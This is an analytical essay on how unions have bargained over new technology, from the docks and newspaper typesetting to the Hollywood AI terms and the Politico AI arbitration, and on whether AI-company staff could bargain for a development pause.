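The synthetic-performer clause for film and television has been tested much less. If studios still regarded synthetics as hypothetical in the spring of 2026, the 2023 version had probably never reached an arbitrator. The notice requirement may have deterred studios, or the technology may not yet have been good enough to be worth the trouble.

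Enforcement of the writers' AI terms depends heavily on what writers notice. The WGA asks members to contact it if a studio has asked them to use AI or given them AI-generated material. A studio that breaks the disclosure rule may be hard to catch, because a writer cannot always tell that AI produced an outline. At least twice a year, the guild can also ask each company to meet about the company's use of AI, but the company can insist on confidentiality.

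The guild has had to look to the studios for help over AI training on scripts, because the studios usually own the copyright. Its magazine, Written By, reports that the guild urged them to "come off the sidelines". A studio that sues an AI developer for taking scripts is on the same side as its writers, but that may change if the studio decides to sell a licence.

### Does the actors' deal protect enough?

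Some actors thought SAG-AFTRA should have refused to set any terms for synthetic performers. Chuck Slavin, a background actor who had run for the union's presidency in 2025, said in the Miami Herald's *SAG-AFTRA members approve deal with major studios* that the deal "normalizes the use of AI replicas and synthetic performers". He wanted the union to take a firm line to protect human performers and their jobs.

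Crabtree-Ireland conceded in France 24's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026) that the terms were not quite a complete prohibition, but called them "a very strong disincentive". He argued that the missing definition could help the actors, because a studio that casts a synthetic performer does not know what an arbitrator will decide or how large the damages will be. He thinks this risk will deter most studios.

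That is plausible for a small role, where the studio might save a few thousand dollars and risk losing more. It is less plausible if synthetics become good enough to replace most of a cast, because the savings would be much larger and a studio might accept one expensive arbitration to find out what an arbitrator would allow. A Tilly Tax would have been more predictable, because the cost would have risen with every role.

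*SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports the union's view that the test and the threat of arbitration will limit AI performers to a few unusual cases. The union's president, Sean Astin, placed the deal "in the vanguard of what any industry wants to achieve". The East Coast dockers' 2025 contract fits that description better, because it bans fully automated equipment outright. The dockers also had an advantage over actors, because shipping lines cannot move the port of New York to a company without a union contract.

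Film production can move much more easily. A company that has not signed with SAG-AFTRA can cast an AI character without notifying anyone, and if audiences like the result, union productions will have to compete with it. Even for companies that have signed, very short dramas made for phones fall under looser terms, with negotiable pay and fewer of the usual protections. If a studio starts to make them on more than an experimental basis, SAG-AFTRA may ask for talks on better terms. If the talks fail, the union can only publish advice for performers who negotiate individually.

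Unions can use political lobbying to reach companies that their contracts don't bind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Writers Guild of America East promises to enforce its contracts strongly, and it also campaigns for public policy that would counter AI developers' use of writers' work.

Low turnout in the actors' vote is another weakness. Only 19.25% of eligible members took part, so fewer than 18% of eligible members voted for the contract. Turnout is often low in Hollywood, and the directors' 41% in 2023 was a record for them. Fewer than 2% of eligible actors voted against the deal, which suggests little organized opposition. But the vote also covered pay and a long-awaited merger of two pension plans, so it is weak evidence of what members thought of the AI terms.

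The length of the contract may matter more than the turnout. Crabtree-Ireland told France 24 that generative AI tools had advanced a great deal in the three years since the strike, and actors will wait four years for their next chance to strike over them. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the deal lets the two sides settle questions on real projects as they arise and write more concrete rules next time. The actors' ability to win such rules will depend on whether the studios still need them in 2030.

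## What makes a technology clause enforceable

Politico, a Washington news company, signed its first contract with its journalists' union in 2024 and promised 60 days' notice before introducing certain AI tools. That August it published AI-written summaries on its homepage without giving notice. The dispute wasn't settled until May 2026, even though the union had a written clause, an arbitrator and public evidence.

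### Five conditions

A technology clause is enforceable if the union can make the employer keep it, or can make a breach cost more than it earns. Five conditions have to hold:

- A party with standing to complain: standing is the legal right to bring a complaint. Under a collective agreement, the union has it. Nobody has it under a voluntary pledge such as Anthropic's six-week delay.
- A breach the union can see: the union must find out about the breach and be able to prove it. Clerks on the East Coast docks won access to the terminals' software for this reason.
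- A neutral who can decide: someone outside both sides must have the power to make a binding ruling, and the union must be able to get one without the employer's permission.
- A remedy that hurts: the ruling must cost the employer more than it gained from the breach.
- A threat that remains when the remedy fails: if the employer ignores the ruling, or pays and carries on, the union needs a further step, usually a court order or a strike.

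The clause must also be lawful. Shipping law defeated the East Coast dockers' container rules despite the fines behind them.

Unions can't always count on access to a neutral arbitrator. Law360's *Federal Unions Urge Court To Scrap Arbitration Restrictions* reports that four federal employees' unions are challenging new limits on arbitration panels. For decades a federal labor agency supplied a panel when a union asked for one, but it now also requires the employer's consent, which an employer that expects to lose has little reason to give.

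### Bargaining over the decision or its effects

A union's chances of winning a technology clause depend partly on whether the employer must negotiate over the subject. If it must, the subject is called mandatory, and the union can hold out for its proposal until the talks reach an impasse, and it can strike. Other lawful subjects are called permissive. Either side may raise them, and a clause that they agree on is binding, but neither side may insist on one to the point of impasse. A union therefore has much more leverage over the decision to buy a machine if that decision is a mandatory subject.

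Two U.S. Supreme Court cases largely define which business decisions an employer must bargain over. In July 1959 Fibreboard, a manufacturer with a plant in Emeryville, California, told its maintenance workers' union that a contractor would take over their work when the union's contract expired four days later. The company expected to save about $225,000 a year. *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964) held that it should have bargained with the union first. Fibreboard had replaced the workers with others doing the same jobs in the same plant, without investing any capital. Its aim was to cut labour costs, which unions and employers had long negotiated over.

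Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wanted a narrow ruling. He thought employers had no duty to bargain over decisions that "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control", and he gave investment in "labor-saving machinery" as an example.

The U.S. Supreme Court moved towards Stewart's view in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981). First National cleaned a nursing home in Brooklyn, which refused to raise the company's weekly fee from $250 to $500. The company gave up the job and dismissed about 35 workers with three days' notice. The workers had recently voted for a union, and the company refused the union's request for a delay to negotiate.

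The Court ruled seven to two for the company. It reasoned that choices about advertising, financing and "product type and design" affect jobs only indirectly, whereas work rules and the order of layoffs are almost entirely about employment. Some decisions eliminate jobs but are made for other reasons. An employer must bargain over those only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. Closing part of a business for purely economic reasons did not meet this test.

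First National still had to bargain over the effects of its decision, and it agreed with the union on severance pay. Effects bargaining, which Larson called "too little, too late" in a law review article on subcontracting, can bring workers money but doesn't cover the decision itself.

The justices said in a footnote that they took no view on automation. *AI in Court* (Reiber, 2025), a union member's account, is therefore too sweeping when it says that workplace technology is not a mandatory subject of bargaining. A company that builds a plant full of robots makes the kind of investment Stewart described. A company that subscribes to an AI agent and dismisses the people who did the same tasks looks more like Fibreboard, which paid its contractor's costs plus a monthly fee and could cancel on 60 days' notice. An AI developer's choice of which model to train next looks more like product design.

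A union that relies on the legal duty to bargain can also wait years for a remedy. The NLRB first dismissed the complaint against Fibreboard, then reversed itself on the same evidence in 1962, after President Kennedy had appointed new members, as Bethel recounts in the Indiana Law Journal. It ordered the company to reopen its maintenance department and rehire the workers, but with back pay only from the date of the second decision. The Supreme Court upheld that order more than five years after the men had lost their jobs.

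### Arbitrators, judges and strikes

Once a union has a clause in its contract, arbitration is usually the faster way to enforce it. Three cases that the United Steelworkers won in 1960 gave arbitrators most of their power. In one of them, an Alabama barge company had contracted out repairs while it laid off its own maintenance workers. Its contract kept anything "strictly a function of management" out of arbitration. The Supreme Court sent the dispute to an arbitrator anyway, because the contract did not clearly put contracting out in that category. Under these rulings, judges had to resolve doubts in favour of arbitration and could not refuse it just because they thought a grievance was weak.

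In another of the cases, a company refused to comply with an arbitrator's award ordering it to rehire workers it had fired for walking out. The Court held that judges must enforce an award based on the contract, even if they would have read the contract differently.

This makes vague wording more useful to a union than it looks. Terms such as "significant additional value" in the actors' contract mean roughly what the arbitrator decides, and the employer has little chance of winning an appeal. But the union has little recourse either if the arbitrator reads the clause narrowly.

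Courts can also hold a union to its no-strike promise. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 barred federal judges from stopping most strikes, but the Supreme Court made an exception in *Boys Markets* (1970). A supermarket supervisor and other employees outside the union's unit had restocked frozen-food cases. The union struck when the store refused to let union members empty the cases and restock them. Because the contract had an arbitration clause and a no-strike promise, the Court allowed a judge to order the strikers back to work, as long as the store also went to arbitration.

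A union therefore can't rely on a strike, its strongest weapon, to enforce an ordinary technology clause until the contract expires. If dockers walked out over a new crane when they could have taken the dispute to arbitration, the employer could ask a judge to order them back to work. The ILA avoids this problem in one situation, because it has the right to withhold labour after an audit.

Unions can ask for injunctions too. In 1976 an appeals court upheld one that stopped Lever Brothers from closing a plant and moving the work while the union pursued its objections. Courts are most willing to grant injunctions when a later ruling could not undo the harm. A union that wanted to stop a training run would probably need one, because an arbitrator who ruled after the run had finished could not undo the training.

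### When the contract expires

Terms stay in force after a contract expires only because of the duty to bargain, so this protection covers only mandatory subjects. A permissive term, such as a clause on product design, could bind a company for the whole contract, but the company can drop it as soon as the contract ends.

In *Litton* (1991), a printing company eliminated one of its typesetting processes and laid off ten workers about a year after its union contract expired. The union said the layoffs broke the old contract's seniority rules. The Supreme Court held that the union could not take the layoffs to arbitration, because they happened after the contract expired and the workers had no right that outlasted it. A union can still arbitrate a breach that occurred before the expiry. In the 1960 case about the walkout, the workers got their jobs back after their contract had ended, with back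 pay that included the time since it ended.

Suppose an East Coast terminal installs a fully automated crane on September 29, 2030, the day before the ILA dockers' contract expires. The ILA can take the terminal to arbitration even if the hearing falls in 2031. If the terminal waits until October 1 and there is no new contract, the union has to file a charge with the NLRB instead, and it wins only if the ban on such cranes is a mandatory subject of bargaining. But the no-strike promise has lapsed too, so the ILA can strike and close the port.

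The strike matters more at that point because the NLRB is slow. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's contract with its journalists expired in 2017, and in 2020 the paper cut their pay and changed other conditions without their agreement. On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal, according to Editor and Publisher's *Post-Gazette union-busters hit dead end at Supreme Court*. The company owes the journalists millions of dollars, but it operated for six years on the terms it had imposed.

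### What a breach costs

An employer that thinks only about money will keep a clause when:

gain from breach < (chance of detection × penalty) + expected cost of a strike

Suppose a company could save $10 million by installing a machine that its contract forbids. If the union discovers and proves the breach, an arbitrator will order the company to pay $12 million. There is also a one-in-five chance of a strike that would cost the company $20 million, which adds $4 million to the expected cost of getting caught. The union can't strike over a breach it doesn't know about, so a lower chance of detection also lowers the expected cost of a strike.

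| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Expected strike cost | Total | Does the company keep the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10.8 million | $3.6 million | $14.4 million | Yes |
| 75% | $9 million | $3 million | $12 million | Yes |
| 50% | $6 million | $2 million | $8 million | No |
| 25% | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million | No |

The company breaks even on the breach when the chance of detection is 62.5%. At 25%, the penalty would have to exceed $36 million, three times its original level, to deter the breach. At 10%, it would have to exceed $96 million. If a no-strike promise covers the dispute, the calculation no longer includes a strike, and the original penalty deters the breach only when the chance of detection is above 83%.

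Unions may find it easier to win better ways to detect violations than a penalty of that size. An honest employer loses very little by letting a few clerks look at a computer system, but a $96 million fine would alarm any employer that thought it might break the clause by accident.

The formula leaves out time. An order to remove a machine hurts the employer less if the machine has already paid for itself. The formula also assumes that the employer knows it is breaking the clause, but employers often say the clause doesn't apply.

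### The Politico arbitration

Politico's union, the PEN Guild, represented more than 270 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), a press release from its parent union, describes two main protections in the 2024 contract:

- Notice: Politico had to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduced AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs.
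- Oversight: any AI used in newsgathering had to meet Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight", in the words that Tani (2025), in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, quotes from the contract.

Politico could launch a tool once it had waited and bargained, but the oversight rule applied for as long as Politico used it.

One of the two products in dispute, Live Summaries, produced AI coverage of the Democratic convention in August 2024 and of the vice-presidential debate that autumn. Politico put the summaries near the top of its homepage, and no human edited them. The NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025) says that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and that someone removed the errors without publishing corrections.

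The second product, Report-Builder, went live in March 2025. Politico developed it with Capitol AI to write policy reports on demand for premium subscribers. Staff tested it by asking what two invented organizations, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, were lobbying Congress about. The tool reported that the basket weavers were worried about data privacy and the plumbers wanted a tax deduction for tips. Another report referred to the "potential overturning" of Roe v. Wade, which the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022.

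Politico denied that the contract covered either tool. Workers told Reiber that the company called the summaries "just transcripts" and said they didn't affect reporters' jobs because reporters don't transcribe events. It also argued that the journalists' contract didn't cover products from its technology and business side. If the arbitrator had accepted that, Politico could have avoided the clause by having another department launch each tool. According to Tani, the company compared Report-Builder to a search engine for its existing journalism, and said that it was still in testing and that subscribers had asked for it.

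The union filed its first grievance in August 2024. The hearing took place on July 11, 2025, and the arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26. He found that Politico had given neither the required notice nor a chance to bargain over either tool, and that both lacked human oversight. In discussing Live Summaries, he found it "difficult to imagine a more literal example of newsgathering" (quoted in TokenRing, 2025). He conceded that AI was clearly faster but wrote that, on accuracy and accountability, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

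Most public accounts of the ruling come from the union, but Politico did not dispute the outcome. Its chief executive and its editor told staff that they respected the decision and would honour the contract, in a statement reproduced in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025).

The two sides then negotiated over the remedy for almost six months. On May 22, 2026, the union announced in the NewsGuild's *Politico agrees to shut down both AI tools* that Politico would close Report-Builder and would not revive Live Summaries. The announcement mentions no payment to the journalists.

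This was a better result than the notice rule alone could have produced. If Politico's only violation had been failing to give notice, it could have given 60 days' notice after the ruling and carried on. The oversight rule was much harder to satisfy, because a tool can't produce reports in seconds if an editor has to check each one first.

The breach was also unusually visible. Union members could print out the errors and tape them to the newsroom wall. They would have had more trouble showing a breach if the tool had worked in the background, such as one that ranked tips for editors.

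The remedy was slow. Report-Builder had been available for about 14 months when Politico agreed to close it, and the union waited 11 months from its first grievance to get a hearing. An AI developer could finish a training run in less time.

Arbitrators have a more familiar remedy when a company dismisses someone. The Washington Post fired the columnist Karen Attiah in September 2025 over social media posts. The arbitrator, Espinosa, heard the case the following June (*In the Matter of the Arbitration*, 2026) and, according to Fortune (2026), ordered the paper to reinstate Attiah with back pay. Arbitrators can easily calculate lost wages, but they have no standard amount to award when a company launches a tool without notice.

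An arbitrator can at least set a deadline for agreeing on a remedy. In September 2026 one ruled that Oxford University Press had broken its contract when it laid off 13 workers in 2024. According to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Oxford University Press Workers Win Historic Offshoring Case*, the arbitrator would impose a remedy by November if the two sides hadn't agreed on one. The East Coast dockers' contract avoids most of the argument over a remedy by setting a fine of $10,000 a day in advance.

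### Gaps in current law

American labour law gives an employer little financial reason to obey it. The NLRB can order back pay and bargaining but cannot fine a company for refusing to bargain. Back pay also does little when a violation doesn't lower anyone's wages, as might happen when a company introduces an AI tool that makes the work worse but leaves pay unchanged.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026) argues that workers need countervailing power because employers are deploying AI in a labour market already tilted against workers. The institute, which is sympathetic to unions, recommends the PRO Act, a bill that Congress has considered several times. The bill would fine employers for breaking labour law and stop them from permanently replacing strikers. Both changes would give employers more to lose from a breach.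 But the bill would not settle whether an employer has to bargain over a decision to automate, so unions would still have to win that right in each contract or persuade the NLRB.

Most journalists also have no union contract to enforce. Only about one in six at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited in the Columbia Journalism Review. The magazine describes the NLRB as underfunded and understaffed.

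### The case for management control

Employers want to keep technology decisions to themselves mainly because bargaining takes time and publicizes their plans. The Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in *First National Maintenance*. It wrote that management may need "speed, flexibility, and secrecy", and that a duty to bargain could give a union "a powerful tool for achieving delay" even if the union had no workable alternative. An employer would also struggle to know when the duty began and how much bargaining was enough. If it guessed wrong, it might owe back pay to people who would have lost their jobs anyway.

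Politico's executives similarly told staff that technology companies were competing for Politico's readers and that "we must adapt quickly". Mathias Döpfner, who runs its parent company, Axel Springer, had predicted that companies would disappear if they didn't use AI extensively. If he is right, a union that delays a useful tool may put its own members out of work, as Kheel warned New York's printers.

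Many contracts already favor management by default. The Washington Post's contract, which runs until December 31, 2026, reserves to the company every business decision that a specific provision doesn't limit, including "the manner and means of operation and production". Under a contract like that, a union without an explicit clause on AI has little to take to an arbitrator.

The argument about delay is sound but limited, and supporters of an AI pause would count the delay as a benefit. It is stronger against a legal duty to bargain than against a clause the employer has signed. Politico had agreed to its notice rule only months before Live Summaries appeared, and waiting 60 days would have delayed the launch of Report-Builder from March 2025 to May at the latest.

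## How much delay the agreements bought, and who paid

New York's printers kept computers out of their composing rooms for about ten years, while the West Coast dockers' 1960 agreement caused no delay after the employers signed it.

### The agreements compared

| Agreement | Gap between availability and use | What the employers gave | How long the terms lasted | What ended them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
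| West Coast docks, 1960 | None after signing; up to about 9 years before | $29 million | 10½ years; the wage guarantee only 5½ | The 1966 renewal dropped the guarantee; the rest expired in 1971 |
| West Coast docks, 2008 | About 15 years to permission, 20 to use | Maintenance work, pay, pensions, minimum crews | 18 years so far | In force to July 2028 |
| East Coast docks, 1969 | None for containers, though dockers repacked about 20% | Royalties and a guaranteed income | 20 years, at most 6 of steady enforcement | A shipping regulator's ruling |
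| East Coast docks, 2025 | More than 30 years and continuing, for full automation | A 62% raise over six years | Under 2 years so far; the ban is older | In force to September 2030 |
| New York printers, 1965 | 10 years to permission, 14 to full use | 1,785 jobs for life and retirement bonuses | 9 years | The Daily News printed without its printers, and the union sold the veto |
| London printers, 1979 | At least 7 years | Continued control of the keyboards | 6 years | The move to Wapping |
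| Hollywood writers, 2023 | None | First-draft pay for rewriting AI text | 3 years so far | In force to May 2030 |
| Hollywood actors, 2023 | None for replicas; about a month for a synthetic performer | Pay for the days a replica replaces | 3 years so far | In force to June 2030 |
| Hollywood directors, 2023 | None that anyone has measured | Human directors; later, a training fund | 3 years so far | In force to June 2030 |

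Each gap is measured from when the employer bought the technology or when someone else was already using it. For automated ports, it starts in the early 1990s, when a terminal in Rotterdam began automating, according to *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). For New York newspapers, it starts in 1964, when the Times and the Daily News each bought an IBM computer. The machines sat in basements until long after they were obsolete, according to a RAND study quoted in *The Adoption of Offset Presses in the Daily Newspaper Industry* (Genesove, 1999).

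Even without a union, employers may wait to buy a new machine until it gets faster or cheaper, or until the old one wears out. The time between a machine becoming available and an employer buying it therefore doesn't show how much delay a union caused. To measure that, we would need to know when the same employer would have bought the machine without a union.

### Newspapers without the veto

The non-union Los Angeles Times was using a computer to drive its Linotypes in 1962, according to History of Information's *At the Los Angeles Times Computers Control Hyphenation & Justification of Text*. In New York, the union gave its consent 12 years after that, and the last Linotype stopped running after 16. This comparison overstates the delay Local 6 achieved, because the Los Angeles paper was one of the first anywhere to try the method.

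Big newspapers also changed slowly for reasons unrelated to unions. Genesove studied the switch to offset presses, which print from a photographic plate, at about 1,500 American dailies between 1964 and 1977. A newspaper that sold 100,000 copies a day switched about six years later than one that sold 10,000. The leading manufacturer's first offset press printed at most 12,000 copies an hour, which was far too slow for a big-city paper.

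A pressmen's union in the local market made no significant difference to when papers adopted offset. This is weak evidence about resistance, because the pressmen liked offset and trained their members to use it. Genesove also reports that the RAND economists James Dertouzos and Timothy Quinn found that unions had no significant effect on when papers adopted computerized typesetting, which the typographers did resist. But their sample of 200 firms started in 1972, when many papers had already converted, and their estimate was an average across unions, few of which had a veto like Local 6's.

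The New York Times switched to offset only in 1979, a year after it retired its Linotypes. The paper may simply have been slow, since its pressmen had no reason to object. But the typographers may also have delayed the switch, because manufacturers built offset presses for use with the new typesetting. Local 6 did keep the computers idle in 1964. It probably delayed the Times by several years but less than the full ten, because a paper of that size would have converted late anyway.

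### Ports in other countries

All ten of the largest American container ports used some automation by June 2023, but only four had automated equipment for moving cargo, compared with nine of the ten foreign ports that GAO examined. Some of the people GAO interviewed blamed the difference on American labour agreements, including their work-preservation rules.

They also gave reasons unrelated to contracts. One estimated that a terminal must handle at least 2.5 to 3 million standard containers a year to recover the investment, and most American ports handle less. Foreign ports move more containers from ship to ship, which is easier to automate than loading trucks, and some European ports are short of workers. Foreign ports also have unions. *Automation Processes in the Port Industry and Union Strategies* (Bottalico 2022) describes unions in Antwerp that have watched automation closely.

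A comparison within the United States gives better evidence that the contracts matter. The country's only three fully automated terminals are in Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to CBS News. The union there accepted robots in 2008, while the East Coast contract bans full automation. The comparison is not conclusive, because Los Angeles and Long Beach also handle enough cargo to justify the expense. The East Coast was no slower to adopt partial automation, since a terminal in Portsmouth, Virginia, had automated equipment by 2007.

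In the 1960s, West Coast employers were sometimes more reluctant to mechanize than the union. The ILWU filed grievances because the shipping lines had not bought enough machinery, and in June 1965 an arbitrator ordered the employers to supply more forklifts and winches, according to Air Freight News. Container tonnage on the coast still rose almost eighteenfold between 1960 and 1970. Slow growth would not have proved union resistance, because *Diffusion of Containerization* (Rua 2014) found that even though countries adopted containers exceptionally fast, individual firms increased their use more slowly.

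### What the port machines delivered

People lose more from a delay if the machine would have worked well. GAO searched for studies published since 2018 and found too few to support broad conclusions about port automation, so it relied on interviews with 34 ports, terminal operators and others in the industry. Most said automation can increase a terminal's capacity. But two operators, one American and one foreign, said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years.

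The trade journal AJOT gives a more favourable account, in which automated terminals move 44% more containers per acre. Both accounts could be right. Automated cranes can stack containers closer together, so a terminal may fit more on its land even if each move takes longer. That is worth much more to a port with no room to expand than to one with empty land.

The equipment is also expensive. A few ports and operators told GAO that recovering the cost could take 10 to 20 years or more, by which time the machines might need replacing. If so, an operator who had to wait five years would probably lose little profit. Automated gates are cheaper, and most of those interviewed thought gates and similar systems had improved performance, so a contract that delayed them would do more harm.

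Half of the people GAO interviewed thought wider supply-chain problems, such as the opening hours of nearby warehouses, were more pressing than automation, according to S&P Global. People in the industry in Los Angeles and Long Beach gave similar answers in the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023), suggesting longer operating hours, inland ports and better training.

Delay can hurt dockers too. One operator told GAO that its terminal used to have two or three injuries a month, some fatal, and had none in the months after it installed automated cranes.

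A study commissioned by the ILWU found that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs, or roughly 650, SupplyChainBrain reports. The Pacific Maritime Association counters that ILWU jobs at the two ports grew by more than 60% between the 2002 technology agreement and 2019. Both figures can be right, because growth in trade can add jobs while automation eliminates others, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) also notes.

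### Do unions reduce investment?

Economists have a standard reason to expect unions to discourage investment in new machines. Suppose a company can spend $10 million on a machine that will bring in $12 million. Once the company has installed the machine and can't resell it, the union threatens to strike and wins a quarter of the income in higher wages. The company is left with $9 million, less than it spent. If it expects this, it won't buy the machine.

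This is called the hold-up problem. IZA World of Labor's *Unions and investment in intangible capital* explains that the hold-up argument assumes the two sides cannot commit to a long contract. New York's publishers and printers did commit to one in 1974, for eleven years. A buyout can therefore encourage investment by settling the union's price before the company spends the money.

Much of the research has looked at spending on research and development (R&D), which is hard to recover. Van Reenen and Menezes-Filho surveyed this literature in *Unions and Innovation*, including the possibility that unions demand higher wages once firms have spent the money. IZA World of Labor concludes that unions reduce R&D in the United States but that researchers have not found the effect in other countries. A later paper, also called *Unions and Innovation*, pooled the existing estimates and found a negative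 effect on investment in innovation in every country it considered. Pooling can detect effects too small to show up in a single study, which may explain the disagreement. The effect had weakened over time and seemed larger where employers could hire and fire more freely.

Studies of whether firms adopt technology are more favourable to unions than studies of whether firms develop it. In the Netherlands, *Automation and collective agreements* found that firms with their own collective agreements invested more in automation than firms without any. If a union raises wages, a machine that replaces workers saves more money. The same firms tended to have slower job growth.

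The most detailed evidence comes from Germany, where employees can elect a works council with legal powers over dismissals and working conditions. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (*Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, 2025) studied plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched production workers at these plants with similar workers at plants without robots, then compared the effect of the robots in plants with and without councils.

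- Adoption: plants with councils were no less likely to adopt robots and had about as many per worker.
- Jobs: councils made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay with their employer. The effect appeared only where replacements were easy to find, since other employers already had a reason to keep their staff.
- Wages: workers in routine manual jobs earned about 3.5% more than they would have without a council, because councils prevented pay cuts.
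- Training: the share of workers in training was about 5 points higher in plants with councils before the robots arrived and 14.5 points higher during the change.
- Productivity: the lead in value added per worker was small and statistically uncertain beforehand, but grew to about 30% afterwards.

The last two results come from fewer than 300 plants, and the councils may not have caused them, since well-run plants might both have councils and use robots better. The councils had a right to be consulted on new technology and could block dismissals unless a court overruled them, but they couldn't veto robots. The study therefore supports job guarantees like those on the West Coast docks, but it can't show what would happen if a union could refuse the machines.

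Other European research casts doubt on the idea that unions necessarily discourage innovation. Findeisen and colleagues cite Simon Jäger and others, who found that giving workers seats on company boards can increase capital investment. *Union Effects on Product and Technological Innovation* (2021) links local bargaining in Britain and Norway to more new products, and argues that unions prefer these to labour-saving methods. *Are Unions Detrimental to Innovation?* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for Italian firms, and suggests that unions can raise productivity by giving workers a voice.

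The newest American evidence on AI falls between these results. *Labor Unions and AI Investment*, by Park, Lee and colleagues, followed public companies and measured their AI investment by the people they employed to work on it. Companies that unionized invested more cautiously, especially where employees already felt their jobs were insecure, but their AI investments were associated with larger gains in company value.

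American employers may react differently because they can more easily avoid a union. Wang and Young (2024), in *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure*, found that newly unionized American workplaces lost jobs and were more likely to close, partly because firms moved production elsewhere. In Germany, workers have a legal right to a works council in any plant with at least five permanent employees, so a firm is less able to avoid one by moving work to another German plant.

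### Who pays for a delay

The usual economic objection is that a union and an employer can agree on terms that suit them both but harm other people. Customers pay higher prices, workers outside the union miss out on jobs, and businesses that depend on the industry fall behind. City Journal makes the last complaint about the East Coast ports, which it expects will "remain behind the global curve".

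The harm to outsiders is clearest on the docks, where it fell on the West Coast's casual workers and New York's consolidators. Job protection can also shut out newcomers unintentionally. In the German study, plants with works councils hired significantly fewer people around the time the robots arrived, although total employment changed by about as much as in other plants.

Customers presumably paid something too, but nobody has a good estimate. Even for the container, Bridgman finds "surprisingly thin" evidence that it reduced freight rates significantly, so it is hard to say how much slower adoption of containers would have cost shoppers. Full-time registered dockers on the West Coast earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*. The employers publish that figure to show their generosity, but the people who buy the cargo must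 be paying part of it.

Defenders of delay start with displaced workers' losses. In *What happens to workers at firms that automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues found that Dutch workers lost 9% of a year's earnings over the five years after their employer automated, mainly because they worked fewer days. Older workers lost more. A slower change gives workers time to retire or retrain. Findeisen and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Beraja and Zorzi in which a government should slow automation if displaced workers face unemployment and can't borrow to get through it.

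*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that competing firms can automate too much even by their own standards. When a firm replaces workers, those workers have less to spend, and every firm in the market loses sales. With N equal firms, the one that automates bears only 1/N of that loss. It will therefore automate another job when

s > kα + ℓ/N

whereas the firms as a group would gain only when

s > kα + ℓ

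Here s is the labour cost saved, ℓ is the total loss of sales, and kα is the cost of adjustment, which rises with the share of work already automated (α). Suppose there are ten firms, and automating a job saves $30,000 in labour, costs $5,000 in adjustment and reduces the firms' combined sales by $40,000. The firm that automates bears a tenth of the lost sales, so its own cost is $9,000 and it goes ahead, though the ten firms together lose $45,000 to save $30,000.

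One firm can't solve this problem by holding back, because the other nine will carry on. An agreement covering all ten could solve it, which is an argument for multi-employer bargaining. However, the model fits a whole economy better than a port. Dockers bought little shipping, so dismissing them did little to reduce demand for it.

This evidence supports protecting workers during a technological change more strongly than it supports blocking the technology. The German plants kept more of their workers while still adopting robots, and New York's printers gained the most when they traded away their veto. None of these studies estimates the value of avoiding a dangerous technology, so they can't show whether an AI pause would do more good than harm.

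### The cases that people remember

The table above overstates what an ordinary union could expect, because histories of union technology agreements mostly describe unions that could close a port or stop a newspaper. Unions too weak to win a clause left no contract to study. Even now, only 20% of services unions in a European survey had an agreement on AI, though 42% were in talks about it, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The newspaper studies, which found no significant effect on average, are probably a better guide.

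Some delays also don't appear in any contract, because the employer never proposed the machine. A few American terminal operators told GAO that they had not adopted automated equipment because they worried about the effect on their workers or expected the union to resist.

Unions may also get too much credit for the payments. Dertouzos and Quinn found in *Contractual responses to structural changes in labor markets* (1985) that displaced newspaper workers with long-term ties to their employers were likely to get some compensation whether or not they bargained collectively, though institutions affected the form of that compensation. Wapping, where the strikers lost their redundancy pay, is a harsh exception.

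New technology can make the next agreement harder to win. Research by Anelli on 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018 found that union membership fell in the regions most exposed to robots, but found no clear decline within the exposed industries. Employment moved to industries where fewer people had ever belonged to a union.

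## Whether staff at AI companies could bargain for a pause

Staff at Google DeepMind, the London-based unit that develops Google's Gemini models, may soon have the first recognized union at a frontier AI developer. They want limits on military work and have not asked for a pause. Some AI safety advocates have proposed a union of AI workers across several companies and countries, which could stop work until the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly. The DeepMind campaign is the closest thing to a trial of that idea.

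The proposal depends on five premises:

- AI researchers are hard to replace.
- They can organize.
- They may lawfully bargain over a pause, and strike for one.
- Enough of them want a pause.
- A stoppage would slow development.

New York's printers could have made the same claims about typesetting computers in 1965, but they lost most of their bargaining power once the Daily News could replace them.

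### The campaign at DeepMind

Google's staff have changed the company's policy without a union. In 2018 thousands of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and several resigned. Google abandoned the contract and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It quietly removed that pledge from its website in February 2025. In late April 2026 it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google kept the deal even though more than 600 employees signed a letter opposing it.

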